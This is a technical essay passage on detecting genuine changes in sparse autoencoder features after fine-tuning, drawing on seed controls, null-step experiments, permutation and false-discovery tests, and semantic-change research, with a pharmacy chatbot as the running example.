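Paulo and Belrose trained all their dictionaries on the same text in the same order, so their figures exclude noise from the choice of text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 50 million. This experiment varies the amount of text as well as the choice of text, so comparing dictionaries trained on two different samples of equal size would be a cleaner control.

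More text may never bring the floor down to zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on a sample and on the full data converge as the data grow, but only if training approaches the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their runs to the training objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. If they are right, training does not reliably reach the best solution.

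Dictionaries disagree partly because they divide up the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one dictionary's unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on another dictionary. The unstable features of different runs also spanned similar subspaces. A developer could therefore check whether a vanished feature's direction lies within the span of the new dictionary's unstable features, but would need to compare the result with that for random directions. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, so even a random direction would lie largely within their span.

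Researchers can also reduce the change that appears when nothing has changed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur, and tuned it briefly. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

### When the noise leaves no room for a signal

A seed control shows how similar two dictionaries are when the model is the same. To interpret that similarity, the developer also needs to know how similar two unrelated dictionaries would be. A common measure is the mean maximum cosine, which finds the closest match for each of the $m$ features in one dictionary and averages the results:

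$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(d_i,d'_j)$$

Two random dictionaries with 16,384 features in 512 dimensions score about 0.175, because with so many directions to choose from, the closest one is always somewhat similar. The apparently converged dictionaries in *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* stayed within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline, which in this example means a score of at most 0.178. An update that replaced every concept in the model could lower that score by only 0.003, so these dictionaries could hardly detect a change in direction.

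Longer training makes the dictionaries more similar. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied a small arithmetic model in which reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. At one layer of Pythia-410M, with enough training, the similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline for every dictionary size tested.

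High similarity partway through training can be temporary. When the arithmetic experiment restarted features that had stopped firing, similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without restarts. A developer should therefore measure the floor at several points in training. Directions and firing patterns should have separate floors, because *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* found that agreement between firing patterns improved more slowly than agreement between directions.

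Starting every dictionary from the same random directions artificially lowers the floor. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had used one seed for every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they think this probably explains why other researchers had matched features so successfully across layers. The effect could be strong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* forced each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and explained variance fell by only about 6 per cent. If training moves two directions in unrelated ways until each has a cosine of 0.8 with their shared starting point, they still have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other.

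Agreement between dictionaries also does not reveal what they all miss. In another experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four dictionary designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. Several runs could therefore agree on the common features and miss every rare one.

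### The null-step experiment

Xu and colleagues retrained the old dictionary after each update, which mixes changes in the model with the effects of further dictionary training. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous 2026 paper, separates the two with a "null step". The researchers retrained the base model's dictionary with the usual recipe, but on activations from the same frozen base model, so any drift came from retraining.

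They compared the null steps with five real fine-tuning chains. One chain used supervised fine-tuning and the rest used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Chain | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 |
| PPO, "flexible" | 8 |
| PPO, "strict" | 6 |
| PPO, "high-KL" | 3 |
| PPO, shuffled labels | 3 |

They retrained a dictionary for each of the 28 checkpoints at layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, 112 in all. For the control, they produced 12 single-step null dictionaries per layer and seven-step null chains with three seeds per layer. They also ran four real and four null seven-step chains at layer 18, using dictionaries of 7,168 features.

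The long null chains matter because retraining noise accumulates. Suppose one null step turns a feature's direction by a cosine distance of 0.015. Seven such steps in unrelated directions would give a distance of about 0.10, so a one-step control would underestimate the noise in a seven-step chain by a factor of almost seven.

For JumpReLU dictionaries, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold, the release gives the null step's share of the drift at layer 18 as 95.1 per cent, or 91.3 per cent after an adjustment for frozen features. The release notes do not define this share, but the quantities they list suggest that it is the average drift in the null chain divided by the average drift in the real one. If so, retraining on an unchanged model reproduced nearly all the apparent drift.

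The adjustment is for features that never fire. Training no longer moves them, so they add zeros to the average. If the two chains have different numbers of such features, the raw share is distorted:

$$\text{raw share}=\text{adjusted share}\times\frac{\text{fraction of live features in the null chain}}{\text{fraction of live features in the real chain}}$$

If the two percentages come from this formula, the null chain had about 4 per cent more live features than the real one.

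A share of 95.1 per cent does not mean that the model hardly changed. Suppose the average cosine distance was 0.1000 in the real chain and 0.0951 in the null chain. These correspond to angles of 25.8 and 25.2 degrees. But if the model's change and the retraining noise pushed a feature in perpendicular directions, the model's contribution would be about 6 degrees, not 0.6, because the cosines of perpendicular turns multiply:

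$$\cos 25.8^\circ\approx\cos 25.2^\circ\times\cos 6^\circ$$

The average also doesn't show how the excess is distributed across features. An excess of 0.0049 per feature adds up to about 35 over 7,168 features. That total could come from a tiny shift in every feature or from an extra cosine distance of 0.5 in just 70 of them, which a developer would want to know about.

Comparing the directions in which a feature moves can help separate retraining noise from a change in the model, and the release includes a direction test at layer 18. Noise should move a feature in a different direction with each seed, while a change in the model should move it in the same direction every time. Averaging the movement over four seeds would halve the random part and leave the consistent part intact. Some consistent movement could still come from a base dictionary that had not finished training, so the developer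 should subtract the average movement in the null chains.

The researchers caution that they varied the seed when fitting dictionaries but did not repeat the fine-tuning runs, so all the real chains use the same sequence of checkpoints. They do not interpret layer 23, because none of their dictionaries reconstructed it acceptably. They also left out an earlier set of BatchTopK dictionaries because a fault had kept the activation threshold from training.

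The null step could also underestimate the noise. A dictionary that already fits the base model should change little when it trains on that model again. Activations from a changed model fit less well, so training on them may cause more arbitrary change as well as more meaningful change. Even so, the experiment is a strong reason to distrust drift measured in retrained dictionaries without a control.

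### Repeating the fine-tune

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's drug dose feature changes after the fine-tune on nutrition advice. To find out whether any fine-tune would have done the same, the developer can train a control model by fine-tuning another copy of the old version, with the same settings, on more of the customer conversations it learned from earlier. If the overlap in the feature's firings falls to 0.5 after the nutrition fine-tune but only to 0.9 in the control, most of the change depends on the nutrition data. The control model could also provide a baseline for tests of behaviour.

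Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows why random noise is not enough of a baseline. The study concerns changes in weights, so its lessons for features are an inference. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of text and measured each update's stable rank, which is low when a few directions account for much of the update. As a fraction of the maximum, the results were:

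| Source of the difference in weights | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Two random initialisations | 0.436 |
| Fine-tune on instructions and answers | 0.097 |
| Fine-tune on Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Fine-tune on Python code | 0.094 |
| Fine-tune on Wikipedia with shuffled words | 0.042 |

The instruction update looks highly structured compared with random noise, but this doesn't show that the structure comes from learning to follow instructions. Training on Wikipedia and code gave almost the same value, and training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated update. The difference between two apparently unrelated checkpoints of another model, OLMo 2 1B, also looked like a fine-tuning update on this measure.

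Altaf's experiments also show that a matched fine-tune needs the same number of steps as well as the same number of tokens. Repeating a run on Qwen with a new seed and a new data sample changed the average stable rank by no more than 0.001. Training on code for as many steps as the instruction run raised it by 0.020. The original code run had as many tokens as the instruction run but took only about 700 steps, compared with 1,850, because code files are long. A developer should therefore choose control examples of similar length so that both counts can match.

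Numerical precision also needs checking. Altaf's first attempt stored the weights at low precision, so rounding erased small updates and 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. A control fine-tune with this fault would give a misleadingly low floor.

Fine-tuning on more customer conversations could change what a feature responds to, so a fine-tune on familiar data is not strictly a no-change control. If the feature did change, the floor would be too high, and the developer might dismiss a real change in the nutrition model. The best safeguard is to read the text on which the feature newly fires in the control model.

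The developer can also repeat the nutrition fine-tune itself with a new seed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives some idea of how much runs can differ. Across four families of reinforcement learning algorithms, the rank correlation between the changes in all features averaged 0.42. The feature for arithmetic operators rose by 0.47, 0.81 and 0.16 in the three runs compared in detail. Weakened features were more consistent than strengthened ones. Between two of the algorithms, the lists of most weakened features overlapped by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the most strengthened. These runs differed in algorithm or data, so they probably varied more than runs that differ only in seed.

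Whether differences between runs count as noise depends on the claim. The pharmacy deploys the model from one run, so if that model's drug dose feature now fires on flour, the alarm will go off for recipes, even if a second run would have turned out differently. But showing that nutrition data broadens this feature requires several runs.

### From no-change scores to a noise floor

Suppose the developer refits the dictionary after the nutrition update, and the features for drug doses and opening hours both get a change score of 0.30. The developer also fits ten control dictionaries to the old version and compares each with the original dictionary. These invented scores are in ascending order:

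| Feature | Ten no-change scores | Average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 0.18, 0.19, 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Opening hours | 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Subtracting the average leaves both features with the same excess, but only the drug dose score is evidence of a change. Without a change in the model, the drug dose feature never scored above 0.22, while the opening hours feature exceeded 0.30 in four of the ten controls.

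The average works better for describing a whole dictionary, as Dubossarsky and colleagues used it to describe a vocabulary. For a single feature, it can be a value that hardly ever occurs, like 0.20 for opening hours. Real features may well behave like this. In the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, most features recurred in nearly every run or almost none, but a feature between these extremes would score low when it recurred and high when it did not.

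Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the no-change scores works better, giving 8.7 for drug doses and 0.7 for opening hours. But it can still mislead when those scores are skewed. If a feature scored 0.05 in nine controls and 0.60 in the tenth, a real score of 0.55 would be 2.6 standard deviations above the average. That seems exceptional, but one control in ten scored higher.

A comparison with the full distribution avoids this problem. With $N$ controls, the developer computes

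$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of no-change scores at least as high as the real score}}{1+N}$$

If the update changed nothing, the real score is another draw from the same process, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Therefore $p$ is the chance of ranking at least this high through noise alone, which is $1/11\approx0.09$ for drug doses and $5/11\approx0.45$ for opening hours.

The drug dose result looks weaker than it should because ten controls can never give a value below 0.09. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 controls. Pooling the no-change scores of similar features needs fewer controls per feature, since 200 features with ten controls each provide 2,000 scores. The features have to be similar in spread as well as firing rate. Pooling only the two features in the table would give the drug dose feature a value of $5/21\approx0.24$, because the erratic scores for opening hours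 would hide its change.

Each control also needs its own dictionary. Five dictionaries make ten pairs, but each dictionary appears in four of them, so one bad fit would distort four of the ten scores. Ten separate controls require the original dictionary and ten others. If the claim is about the nutrition data rather than the deployed model, each control should also include its own fine-tune on familiar data before the refit. Adding up separate floors for the seed, the training text and the fine-tune would be less reliable, because cosine distances are not additive.

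## Choosing which features to flag

A no-change control shows how surprising one feature's score is, but a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, and a reviewer has time to read examples for perhaps a few dozen, so a detector has to select which ones to review. In research on word change, a detector that does well on a list of chosen words can flag mostly unchanged words when it searches a whole vocabulary.

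### How rare changes spoil a good detector

The German list in the SemEval benchmark has 48 words, of which about 17 changed in meaning. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of changed items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unchanged ones. On this list it would flag about 14 changed words and 0.3 unchanged ones, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right.

Now suppose an update changes 16 features in a dictionary of 16,384. The same detector catches about 13 of them, but 1 per cent of the other 16,368 features is 164. The share of flags that are right is

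$$\frac{0.80\times16}{0.80\times16+0.01\times16{,}368}=\frac{12.8}{12.8+163.7}\approx0.07$$

The detector is equally good in both cases, but changed items make up a third of the list and only a thousandth of the dictionary. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.08 per cent of unchanged features. The benchmark cannot show whether a detector is that accurate, because even one that made no mistakes on the 31 unchanged German words could still wrongly flag up to about 9 per cent of unchanged words in general.

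Short lists are also a poor basis for choosing between detectors. For the 37 English words, Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a detector that classifies 24 words correctly may be no better than one that classifies 20 correctly. They also note that some systems' scores on the benchmark had a correlation above 0.8 with word frequency, although the benchmark's designers had tried to control for frequency.

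A reported false-positive rate doesn't always measure the share of flags that are wrong. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for their crosscoder, but they count a false positive only when a method finds no feature that causes a fine-tuned model's new behaviour. A method could flag one such feature along with a hundred irrelevant ones and still have a rate of zero. Their null comparison is more informative, because the relative decoder norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, far from the values that would mark a feature as new.

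### What happens in a full search

Hamilton and colleagues tested three kinds of word vector both ways, on 28 known shifts and in the search of English fiction described earlier:

| Type of vector | Known shifts in the right direction | Genuine shifts in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 100% | 7 |
| Compressed counts | 93% | 4 |
| Uncompressed counts | 77% | 1 |

Uncompressed counts did passably on the known shifts but very badly in the search. Most of their top ten were words like "know" and "would", which Hamilton and colleagues classed as borderline because the words had begun to appear in different contexts in novels, but their meaning had not clearly changed. Ten words per method is a small sample, and Hamilton and colleagues judged the words themselves, though they consulted dictionaries and historical texts.

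In a later study, *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery*, Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues (2021) searched 500 German words for changes in meaning and had eight people judge the results. The judges confirmed 18 of the 27 words (67 per cent) flagged using skip-gram vectors and 17 of the 30 (57 per cent) flagged using vectors from BERT, a language model that represents each occurrence of a word separately.

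These percentages are high partly because change was common. The judges also found a change in 10 of 30 words picked at random, so the odds that a random word had changed were 10 to 20. The odds for a word flagged by skip-gram vectors were 18 to 9, which is four times as high. In the dictionary above, the odds that a random feature has changed are 1 to 1,023. If a flag multiplied those odds by four as well, 0.4 per cent of flagged features would have changed.

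Umarova and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, on two very different collections of English text. The first was the SemEval benchmark's text, with about 6.5 million words from the nineteenth century and 6.7 million from the twentieth. The second was everything posted on the Liverpool supporters' forum in the two periods mentioned earlier, about 20 million words.

They used four language models and three families of methods. One family works directly with the vectors for a word's occurrences, for example by averaging them in each period and comparing the averages. Another sorts the occurrences into clusters and compares how they are distributed across the clusters in the two periods. The third uses the model to generate substitutes for the word in each sentence, then compares the substitutes between periods.

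For each collection, they took the 15 words that earlier annotators had rated as most changed and checked where each method ranked them in the vocabulary. If those words had filled the top 15 places, their average rank would have been 8. The best average for any basic method was 351 on the forum and 3,405 on the benchmark text.

A low rank for known changes is not a failure if the words above them changed even more. Umarova and colleagues therefore took the 15 highest-scoring words from one BERT method in each family, leaving out names, and recruited volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer saw up to five sentences from each period and decided whether the word's main sense differed. At least three people judged each benchmark word. The table shows how many of the 15 had really changed:

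| Method | Benchmark text | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Average vectors | 14 | 3 |
| … scaled by frequency | 14 | 6 |
| … scaled by frequency and part of speech | 13 | 4 |
| … with a permutation test | 11 | 8 |
| … with a permutation test and false-discovery control | 13 | 6 |
| Clusters | 14 | 8 |
| … scaled by frequency | 14 | 7 |
| … scaled by frequency and part of speech | 12 | 8 |
| Substitutes | 12 | 6 |
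| … scaled by frequency | 12 | 3 |
| … scaled by frequency and part of speech | 12 | 4 |

On the forum, eight of the eleven variants got fewer than half of their top words right. The lists would probably have looked worse with the names left in. Umarova and colleagues suggest that the methods did better on the benchmark text because its two periods are far apart, which gave words more time to change. This fits the arithmetic above, since a flag is less likely to be false when more words have changed.

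Scaling compares each word with others of similar frequency, much like the adjusted score for features described earlier. It usually moved the known changes up the ranking. With the substitutes method and the XLM-R model, their average rank on the forum improved from 1,211 to 80. In the top 15, scaling doubled the number of real changes for average vectors but halved it for substitutes.

Permutation tests, explained below, had mixed effects too. For average vectors on the forum, the test raised the number of real changes in the top 15 from 3 to 8. But four of the 15 known changes failed the test, which worsened their average rank from 547 to 3,396.

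With only 15 words in each list, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the table is weak evidence for choosing one method over another. The contrast between the two collections is much more convincing. Newer metrics still need this kind of test. Goworek and Dubossarsky evaluated theirs in seven languages, but only on benchmark words.

### Why unchanged words score highly

In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) scored 690 words for change in meaning across five decades of American English, from the 1960s to the 2000s, and examined the ten highest scores. None came from a clear case of a word gaining or losing a sense.

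Some high scores came from bursts of a single topic. "Indirectly" stood out in the 1990s because of one long article listing how many shares executives held "directly and indirectly". "Mg" changed when the collection began to include recipes with nutritional information. The phrase "mg cholesterol" occurred 128 times in the 1990s and never before. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) reports a similar problem with "face", whose high score came mainly from a few compounds that had become much more or less common.

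"Banish" scored highly because the collection included almost all of a 1996 novel with a character called Banish. When Kutuzov and colleagues repeated the search with word2vec vectors, nearly all of the top ten words were names. "Traditionally" scored highly for a grammatical reason. Writers in the 1990s sample used it less often to modify adjectives, in phrases like "traditionally male".

A change of genre or subject can affect the scores of many words at once. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of "male", which has kept its meaning but now occurs in discussions of gender equality. Very frequent function words, such as "of" and "but", also often get high scores because they appear in so many contexts. Umarova and colleagues therefore removed the most frequent words before ranking.

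Some content words behave like function words. "Progressive" scored about 0.78 for every pair of decades, because its contexts vary so much that any two samples look different. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest scoring random halves of a single period against each other, which is a simple no-change control.

None of these studies looked at features inside a model, so the counterparts in this table are inferences:

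| Cause in words | Possible counterpart in a model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of one topic | One long recipe in the probe set supplies most of a feature's new firings | Count documents as well as tokens |
| A change in grammar | The drug dose feature fires on "ibuprofen" instead of "200 mg" in the same sentences | Compare firing by sentence as well as by token |
| Names | A feature for mountain tops fires on a vitamin brand called Summit | Look for one name behind the new firings |
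| A change of genre | After training on chats, features for greetings and lists fire more on every kind of text | Compare with a fine-tune on other chats |
| Function words | A feature active on most tokens changes slightly on each, and the small changes add up | Compare with features that fire about as often |

The grammatical case could be especially misleading. If the feature moved from the amount to the name of the medicine in every sentence, its token overlap would fall to zero, but an alarm that checks whole messages would work as before. Whether the brand name counts as a change in meaning depends on the definition. A feature that fires on Summit vitamins has a new kind of input, and the developer may want to know about it even if nobody would say that the concept of a mountain had changed.

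### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether the difference between two samples is larger than randomly dividing the same data would produce. Suppose a feature's average activity is 1, 2, 2 and 3 in four conversations from before an update, and 4, 5, 5 and 6 in four different conversations from afterwards. The averages differ by 3. If the update made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so all 70 ways of dividing the eight conversations into two groups of four were equally likely. Only two of them give a difference of at least 3 in either direction, so the p-value is $2/70\approx0.03$.

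With larger samples there are too many divisions to list, so researchers shuffle the labels at random a few thousand times. They then calculate the p-value with the same formula as for no-change controls, using shuffles in place of controls. Liu, Medlar and Glowacka (2021) combined this kind of test with BERT-style vectors in *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings*, mainly to help researchers with small historical collections. Umarova and colleagues used this version.

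If both versions of the model run on the same conversations, the developer should swap the "before" and "after" labels within each conversation instead of shuffling all the labels together. This works for a score such as the change in average activity, but not for overlap, because swapping the labels doesn't change the number of shared firings or total firings. Every shuffle would give the real score, so every feature would have a p-value of 1.

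The unit the developer shuffles also matters. The article about share dealings contains 27 sentences with "indirectly" and "hold". Shuffling sentences treats these as 27 independent pieces of evidence, while shuffling whole articles treats them as one. For a chatbot, whole conversations would correspond to whole articles. If the developer refits the dictionaries, shuffling inputs cannot reproduce the noise from the random start, so the developer still needs no-change dictionaries.

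Even a valid test measures only whether a difference is larger than chance would likely produce, so a tiny difference can pass. If a feature fires 50,000 times on one sample and 52,000 times on another, and the firings are independent, the p-value is below one in a billion. But a 4 per cent rise is unlikely to make the feature's label wrong. The developer should therefore set a minimum change as well as a p-value threshold.

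### Correcting for thousands of tests

If the developer tests 16,384 unchanged features and flags every p-value below 0.05, about 819 will be false flags. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5 per cent. Here the threshold becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{16{,}384}\approx0.000003$$

With $N$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(1+N)$, so a feature needs at least 327,679 shuffles to have any chance of passing, or about 5.4 billion for the whole dictionary. A shuffle only rearranges stored numbers, so the developer doesn't have to rerun the model, but this many shuffles still take a lot of computation. The developer can avoid most of it by running a thousand shuffles for every feature and continuing only with the features whose real score is higher than nearly all of their shuffled scores.

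False-discovery control is less strict. It allows some false flags but limits their expected share of all flags to a chosen level $q$. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ features from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. It then flags the features with the $k$ smallest p-values. Suppose ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.041 and five above 0.2, and $q$ is 0.05. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags three features. Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level would flag one, and an uncorrected threshold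 of 0.05 would flag five.

In the dictionary of 16,384 features, flagging 13 with $q=0.10$ requires the thirteenth p-value to be at most 0.000079. About 12,600 shuffles per feature are enough to produce a p-value that small, a small fraction of what a Bonferroni correction would require. The standard guarantee applies when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. Features that fire on the same tokens are correlated, so the limit set by $q$ may not hold exactly.

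Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, handles correlated features differently, by creating a "knockoff" of each feature. This is an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A real feature has to predict the outcome better than its copy, and the method estimates the number of false flags from the number of copies that predict it better than their originals. Enkhbayar applied this to 512 very active features in Pythia-70M to find which ones help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method selected 129 features with a false-discovery limit of 10 per cent.

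A feature can fail the test because a similar feature already provides the same information, so the test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 per cent carry no relevant signal. The guarantee also relies on the copies having realistic values. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, which is a questionable fit for features that are often exactly zero.

A developer could try the same method to find features that distinguish an old version of a model from a new one, though nobody seems to have done so. One obstacle is that, at a 10 per cent limit, the procedure flags either no features or at least ten. If an update changed only five, the procedure would either flag none or include at least five wrong ones.

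None of these corrections removes the false flags that come from topic bursts, names or changes of genre. The recipes did change the contexts of "mg", so a permutation test should find the difference significant. This is probably part of why the tests helped Umarova and colleagues less than they had expected.

### A test based on how similar the uses are

*Statistical Semantic Change Detection via Usage Similarities* (Aida, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that comes closer to measuring meaning because it starts from people's judgements. SemEval's annotators scored pairs of sentences containing the same word from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). The test arranges these scores in a square table with four blocks, two for pairs of sentences from the same period and two for pairs from different periods. If the word's meaning has not changed, all the scores should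 come from one distribution, but if it has, each block may have its own.

For each set of scores, the method computes how likely they are, averaged over every possible distribution. If $L$ is the number of scores and $n_k$ the number of scores equal to $k$, this is

$$P=\frac{3!\;n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!\,n_4!}{(L+3)!}$$

For the "stable" hypothesis, the formula is applied once to all the scores. For the "changed" hypothesis, it is applied to each block and the results are multiplied. Suppose there are 16 scores, four in each block. If every score is 4, "stable" is about 1,500 times as likely as "changed", because the scores don't need four separate distributions. If the scores are 4 within periods and 1 across them, "changed" is about 8 times as likely as "stable".

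The method chooses whichever hypothesis makes the scores more likely, so it produces no p-value. On the benchmark, it correctly classified 76 per cent of English words, 80 per cent of German and 89 per cent of Swedish, beating the best earlier systems in all three languages. Of the 20 word sets with results, it did better than always guessing the more common answer on 11, equally well on six and worse on three.

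The comparison with earlier systems gives the new method an advantage, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same human scores that Aida and colleagues give their method as input. The earlier systems had only the texts. The method also treats the scores as independent, although one unusual sentence can lower the scores of every pair that includes it.

Choosing the hypothesis that makes the scores more likely assumes that a word is as likely to have changed as not, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But in a dictionary where 16 of 16,384 features have changed, the scores would have to be more than 1,023 times as likely under "changed" as under "unchanged" before a feature was more likely than not to have changed. The ratio of 8 in the example is far too small. Aida and colleagues' score for "plane", which went from geometry to aircraft, gives a ratio of about $e^{332}$, which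 is easily large enough, though the independence assumption probably inflates it.

This test seems better suited to confirming flags than to finding them. A reviewer or a language model could score the similarity of the passages that activate a feature before and after the update. This is feasible for 50 flagged features but would be expensive for a whole dictionary. Aida and colleagues have not tested their method with automatic scores.

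### An order for human review

Features that matter to the developer should be tested separately from the rest of the dictionary. If the pharmacy uses 20 features in alarms or to steer the chatbot, testing those 20 on their own gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, which requires only 399 shuffles per feature. The word methods do well on a short list like this, chosen in advance.

For the other features, a second probe set removes many false flags with little extra work. If the 1 per cent errors are independent, about 2 of the 164 false flags and about 10 of the 13 true flags will recur on the second set, so 86 per cent of the remaining flags will be right. The errors won't be completely independent, because a change of genre affects both sets.

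The developer can then rank the remaining features by how much they affect the model's output. A feature's activity is a poor guide to this effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe a model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most associated with the task hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the problem, but their broader results support the same conclusion.

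Testing every feature by intervention is slow, but a gradient gives a quick estimate. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ records how fast an output $F$, such as the log-probability of the answer, changes as each number in the activation changes. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation at a token, so its effect is roughly

$$-f_i(x)\;d_i\cdot\nabla F(x)$$

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, Guo and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a regression on the feature's activity. The estimates are most reliable for small changes, so the developer should still run a real intervention on the top-ranked features.

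A sensible order of work would be:

1. Review every feature used in an alarm or for steering, whatever its score.
2. Test the remaining features with false-discovery control and a minimum size of change, and keep those that pass on both probe sets.
3. Run the checks for bursts, names, grammar, genre and very frequent features, and set aside the flags they explain.
4. Group features that changed on the same passages, since one cause may lie behind all of them, and start with the group that has the largest estimated effect on the output.
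5. For each feature under review, show a reviewer five passages that activate it in each version, without revealing which version is which, and ask whether they are about the same thing.

The reviewer should also see some unflagged features without being told which they are, just as the judges in Kurtyigit and colleagues' study were shown random words. Hardly any unflagged features will have changed, so if the reviewer reports a change in 6 out of 30 of them, the reviewer has probably also wrongly confirmed a good number of the flagged ones.

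## Testing the monitor with planted changes and against behaviour

Reading passages blind can confirm that a flagged feature has changed, but it cannot reveal changed features that the monitor missed. Nobody has a complete list of what changed in a real update, so nobody can count the misses. Researchers studying word change avoided this problem by planting the changes themselves.

### Giving a word a second sense

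Dubossarsky and colleagues compared alignment with temporal referencing on words whose changes they knew, using a procedure they call sense injection. They shuffled a collection of contemporary American English and divided it into seven artificial periods, so that no word changed naturally between them. They then paired nouns as recipients and donors. Each recipient kept its own sentences in every period. From the third period on, they also added the donor's sentences in steps of 25 per cent, replacing the donor word with the recipient. For example, if "shoulders" receives the contexts of "horde", then "a horde of tourists" becomes "a shoulders of tourists".

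They added sentences instead of swapping them because most words already have several senses, and removing some of the recipient's own sentences could have introduced a second, uncontrolled change by shifting the balance between those senses.

Adding sentences also makes the recipient word more frequent, and frequency affects change scores. The control words therefore received extra sentences of their own at the same rate, until both groups had doubled in frequency.

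A word counted as changed if the highest of its six change scores fell in one of the four steps with new sentences. The table shows the percentage of words classified correctly, for unrelated pairs like "shoulders" and "horde", related pairs like "maker" and "creator", and controls:

| Type of vector | Unrelated sense added | Related sense added | Controls | Average of changed and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
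| Skip-gram, aligned | 86 | 78 | 37 | 59 |
| Skip-gram, temporal referencing | 91 | 78 | 57 | 70 |
| Counts, aligned | 83 | 73 | 52 | 65 |
| Counts, temporal referencing | 83 | 73 | 54 | 66 |
| Random guessing | 67 | 67 | 33 | 50 |

No method separated the groups well. Related senses were harder to detect, and they are probably more realistic, since words often gain senses close to the ones they have. Including the controls also changed the ranking a lot. Aligned skip-gram vectors came second on the changed words alone but worst overall, because of their false alarms on the controls.

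Each step added the same number of donor sentences but did not change the meaning by the same amount. If donor and recipient are equally common, the donor's share of the sentences rises from 0 to 20, 33, 43 and 50 per cent. The first increase is the largest, and the average change scores peaked at that step. The controls' scores fell steadily, probably because the extra sentences made their vectors less noisy.

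### The same design for a model

Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether its monitor would detect the drug dose feature spreading to recipes. The developer collects 6,000 questions about cooking and writes two answers to each, an ordinary one and one that treats ingredients like medicines, for example by recommending checking with a pharmacist before using 200 g of flour. The developer then fine-tunes five copies of the chatbot, with the second kind of answer making up 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the data. The questions, their order and the number of training steps stay the same.

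In place of the control words, the developer uses a matched harmless series, made by replacing the same answers with ordinary ones in different wording. The feature's change score should rise along the first series and stay near the noise floor along the harmless one. If it rises equally in both, the monitor is responding to new text regardless of what the model learns from it.

Planting a change in a model is less direct than planting one in word vectors. Word vectors summarise the text, so adding the donor's sentences directly changes what they must represent. With a model, a developer can change only the training data, and the model may not learn what the developer intended. It could form a separate feature for flour, or learn the warning in layers above the dictionary. The developer therefore needs independent evidence that the drug dose feature broadened, such as a blind reading of the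 passages that activate it. The monitor's score cannot provide this evidence, because the experiment is testing that score.

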